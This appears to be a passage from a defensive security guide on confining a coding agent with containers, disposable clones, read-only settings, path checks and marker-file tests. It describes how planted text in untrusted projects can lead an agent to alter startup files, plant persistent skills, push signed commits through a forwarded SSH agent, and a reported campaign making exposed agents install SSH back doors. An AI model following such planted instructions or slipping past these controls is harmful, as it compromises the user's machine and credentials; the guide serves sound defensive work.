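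A letter marks each result that holds only if a particular part works correctly: P for the agent's path check, C for the container's settings and software and the kernel, and R for the person reviewing the changes.

| Setup | The write tool tries to change .bashrc | A terminal command tries to change .bashrc | The write tool uses a workspace link to .bashrc | A host program finds a planted file in the project |
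|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | .bashrc changes | .bashrc changes | .bashrc changes | The planted command runs |
| Safe root only | Refused (P) | .bashrc changes | Refused (P) | The planted command runs |
| Container with the project bind-mounted | Host file unchanged (C) | Host file unchanged (C) | Host file unchanged (C) | The planted command runs |
| The same container plus a safe root | Refused (P), and host file unchanged even if the check fails (C) | Host file unchanged (C) | Refused (P), and host file unchanged even if the check fails (C) | The planted command runs |
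| Container with a disposable copy and reviewed export | Host file unchanged (C) | Host file unchanged (C) | Host file unchanged (C) | Nothing runs before export (C); afterwards, whatever the review misses can run (R) |

Results without a letter follow from the design, so better code wouldn't change them.

In the fourth setup, a write-tool request reaches the real .bashrc only if the path check and the container both fail. One careless mount, such as mounting Ana's whole home directory, leaves only the path check to protect the file.

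The link column covers only what the agent writes. A link stores its target as text, and each system looks up that text in its own directory tree. A link to /home/ana/.bashrc in a bind-mounted project leads nowhere useful inside the container, but on the host it leads to Ana's real file. If she then runs a formatter there that follows links when it writes, it changes her startup file.

### What a safe root adds inside a container

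A safe root can separate the agent's own state from the project when the container can write to both. The default safe root in the official Hermes image, /opt/data, contains that state. If Ana mounts her project at /workspace and changes the safe root to /workspace, the write tools can edit the project but not the state. They also return a clear error if the agent tries to write to /home/ana/.bashrc.

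The separation doesn't restrict the terminal tool, which runs under the same account and can write to /opt/data directly. To stop shell commands from writing there too, Ana needs a read-only mount or different file ownership. Nous Research deliberately lets the agent change its skills, memory, plugins and configuration so that it can improve itself.

Whether both controls are essential depends on where the tools run. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a Claude Code configuration where permission rules stop the Read tool from opening credential files and the sandbox stops shell commands from opening them. Each layer covers tools that the other misses, so Magpie needs both. When the whole agent runs in a container, the container covers every tool and the safe root is a useful extra.

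### A recommended configuration

This configuration is for an agent that has a terminal tool and reads strangers' projects. The whole agent runs in the container because sandboxing only its shell commands can leave other tools running on the host. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes Claude Code's built-in sandbox as insufficient for unattended work for this reason, since file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. Hermes also skips its dangerous-command checks when it sends commands to a container but keeps them for local commands, so an agent running entirely inside the official image should still have these checks.

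1. Give the agent a disposable clone. Ana clones the project into a Docker volume and mounts that volume at /workspace, with nothing else from her home directory except a new, separate folder for Hermes's state. The agent then has no route to .bashrc, and her editor never sees the clone. She can't watch the edits appear as they happen, and the clone lacks untracked files, such as local settings, that the project may need to run.

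Docker Sandboxes has a similar clone mode, which Docker's *Isolation layers* recommends for unfamiliar agents. This mode mounts the original repository read-only beside the clone, so the agent can still read an untracked .env file containing passwords. Ana's volume avoids this if she doesn't mount the original. If the agent also needs a shared library, she can mount it read-only. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* advises adding directories only when the agent needs them.

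2. Make the settings read-only. After setup, Ana mounts config.yaml and .env read-only over the copies in /opt/data, so that neither a write tool nor a shell command can weaken the agent's checks. The cost is that she has to change settings from the host, and Hermes can't save her answer when she chooses to approve a command permanently.

Attackers have already used agents to make lasting changes. Nous Research reports that in June 2026, people scanning the internet found Hermes dashboards with no login and made the agents plant an SSH key as a back door. Nous Research calls this a persistence campaign through MCP configuration. The attackers instructed the agents directly instead of hiding instructions in a README, but this step and the narrow mount restrict the same kind of write. Hermes now requires a login for any dashboard reachable from outside the machine.

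Other vendors protect settings inside the project too. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex keeps .git, .codex and .agents read-only in a writable workspace, though it protects the last two only if they already exist as directories. Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks writes to Git hooks and several Claude Code settings at the project root, but on Linux it lists the paths to block at launch, so it misses repositories that the agent creates later. In a disposable clone, the agent needs a writable .git folder to commit its work, so Ana can't make that folder read-only and has to keep it off the host instead.

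3. Leave out Docker's control socket, because a process that can use it can have Docker write anywhere on the host. The agent then can't build images or start a test database in a container. If it has to, Ana can use a microVM with its own Docker engine. She should also check the agent's MCP servers. According to Docker, local servers registered through its MCP gateway run on the host, and any container they start uses the host's Docker.

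4. Run the agent as an ordinary user, with as few capabilities as possible. This makes many kernel flaws harder to exploit and protects files that belong to root. The official Hermes image already runs the agent under an unprivileged account. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives a stricter example, with no capabilities, no external network, a read-only root file system and a limit of 100 processes. The main cost is that the agent can't install system packages, so Ana has to rebuild the image whenever it needs one.

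Docker lets the agent use sudo inside its microVMs because it relies on the hypervisor to confine the agent. That is reasonable if the virtual machine shares very little with the host, but Claude Cowork's local mode showed that root access in a guest is risky when the host shares too much. In an ordinary container, it is better to run the agent as an unprivileged user. Ana could add gVisor for more separation. Anthropic puts its overhead at almost nothing for pure computation, but programs that open and close many files can run 10 to 200 times slower.

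5. Set the safe root to /workspace. This keeps the write tools out of the agent's state. The agent can no longer edit its skills with those tools, which is a small loss while it is working on a stranger's project.

The root has to be the path the agent sees. Nous Research's sample configuration for cautious users combines the Docker backend with a root that looks like a host path, and adds Hermes's home as a second root. Ana should change the first root to /workspace and omit the second.

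6. Review the changes before they reach the host. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* shows how this works in clone mode. The user fetches the agent's branch, which downloads the commits without touching the working files, then compares it with the main branch and merges only what she wants. Docker advises treating the agent's files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. This takes time and attention, and Ana loses any work she hasn't exported when she deletes the clone. For a project that doesn't use Git, Anthropic suggests an overlay file system, which stores changes in a separate layer for the user to inspect, apply or discard.

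The review protects Ana only if the agent has no other way to deliver its work. By default, Docker Sandboxes forwards her SSH agent, the program that holds her unlocked keys. The private keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can send requests to authenticate or sign with them. If the network rules allow the connection, an agent following planted text could therefore push a branch to Ana's Git server, and an automatic build might start before she has read the changes. The agent could also sign the commits with her key, so a valid signature wouldn't show that she had approved them. Ana should turn off the forwarding for this kind of work. Processes in a local sandbox can also put text on the host's clipboard, so Docker advises checking the clipboard before pasting.

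With all six steps in place, the agent's access looks like this:

| Path in the container | Contents | Write tool | Terminal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| /workspace | The disposable clone | Can write | Can write |
| /opt/data | Memories, skills and scheduled jobs | The safe root refuses | Can write |
| /opt/data/config.yaml and .env | Settings and API keys | The safe root refuses | The kernel refuses |
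| /opt/hermes | The agent's program | The safe root refuses | The kernel refuses |
| /home/ana | Nothing from the host | The safe root refuses | Can't reach the host's files |

The second row is the main remaining weakness. A shell command can still plant a skill that influences later sessions, so the state folder should be new and used only for this project. Ana can delete the folder along with the clone, but the agent will then start each stranger's project with no memory.

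The container also doesn't protect what Ana puts inside it. OpenAI warns that if a user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including the Codex login. OpenAI recommends this setup only for trusted repositories. Ana should therefore use API keys with a low spending limit and keep other credentials out of the container.

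### A test with marker files

Ana can test the configuration with marker files, which contain only a known word. Before starting, she creates /home/ana/marker.txt on the host. Inside the container, she creates the directory /workspace-old, puts another marker in it, and gives the agent's account permission to write there. Without that permission, an ordinary file-permission error could be mistaken for the safe-root check blocking the write.

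1. Ask each tool to create a file in /workspace. Both writes must succeed, because otherwise a later refusal may only mean that the tool is broken.
2. Ask the write tool to change /home/ana/marker.txt. It must return a safe-root error, and no such file may appear in the container. Then try the same write with the terminal tool. That command may fail or create a file in the container, but the marker on the host must stay the same.
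3. Ask the write tool to change the marker in /workspace-old. It must refuse. If it doesn't, the check is probably comparing the text of paths instead of whole names.
4. Put a link in /workspace that points to /tmp/new-marker.txt, which doesn't exist yet, and ask the write tool to write through the link. It must refuse, and the target must still not exist afterwards.
5. Ask the terminal tool to add a comment to config.yaml. The kernel must refuse.
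6. Have the agent add a build step to the clone that creates an empty file called host-ran in the home directory of whoever runs it. On the host, open the original project in the editor, run Git and open a new terminal. The host must have no host-ran file. Then fetch the agent's branch and check that the new build step is visible in the comparison.

The last test has to include the programs Ana normally uses, because some run project code when she wouldn't expect it. According to Zed, a Rust language server, which gives the editor its error messages and suggestions, can run macros from the project, and some shell prompts run Git every time they appear. If Ana bind-mounts the project instead of using a clone, she also has to check .git/hooks herself, because Git's comparison doesn't show changes there.

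Test 2 checks the safe root in its first half and the container in its second. An unchanged marker file on the host doesn't show that the safe root works, because the container would have protected it anyway.

If the model declines to attempt a write, the controls haven't been tested. Ana should look for the tool call in the agent's log and inspect the files herself rather than rely on the agent's summary. Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox without involving the model, which gives a cleaner test of the terminal restrictions.

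She should also find out what happens when a sandbox can't start. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed if a required package is missing. The failIfUnavailable setting makes it refuse to start instead. To stop the model from asking to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, allowUnsandboxedCommands has to be false. Codex is stricter in one respect. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, it refuses to run a command if the platform can't enforce the selected policy.

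A sandbox can start successfully with the wrong settings. If the settings file for Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime is missing, the runtime starts with built-in defaults that block writes to the project. Test 1 would reveal this immediately, but a test that tried only forbidden writes would still pass.

These tests catch wrong mounts and the most common path-check mistakes, but they can't rule out a check-to-write race or an unknown kernel flaw. Ana should repeat them after updating the agent or Docker, or changing a mount.

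### When a lighter setup is enough

A safe root alone is reasonable for an agent that cannot run code and reads only trusted material, such as one that tidies Ana's own notes. Preventing an agent from running code in Hermes requires turning off both the terminal and the tool that runs scripts. Attackers then supply none of the text the agent reads, and their code can't rearrange the directories during a write. Ana also doesn't have to maintain a container.

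An agent working on Ana's own code may still read untrusted material, such as a web page or the README of a package she installed. Codex normally takes its web results from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces exposure to hostile live pages, but OpenAI still tells users to treat those results as untrusted.

If Ana only wants an explanation of a stranger's project, the agent doesn't need write access, so she can mount the project read-only or use Codex's read-only mode. OpenAI recommends that mode for any folder without version control, where a bad edit would be harder to undo.

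When Ana is doing everyday work on her own project and watching the agent, a sensible middle course is to combine an OS-level sandbox around the terminal with a path check on the write tools. Anthropic suggests the built-in sandbox for this kind of work. By default, it stops commands from changing .bashrc, but they can still read most of the computer, including SSH keys, unless she denies access to those directories. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar principle for the company's own staff, in which routine actions inside a fixed boundary go ahead and riskier ones stop for review.

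Hermes users can also turn on checkpoints, which are off by default. Hermes then saves a snapshot of the project before its write tools change a file and before certain destructive shell commands, and the user can restore one file or the whole project. Nous Research includes checkpoints in its cautious sample configuration. They help when the agent damages Ana's own code, but restoring a file doesn't undo what a host program did after running it.
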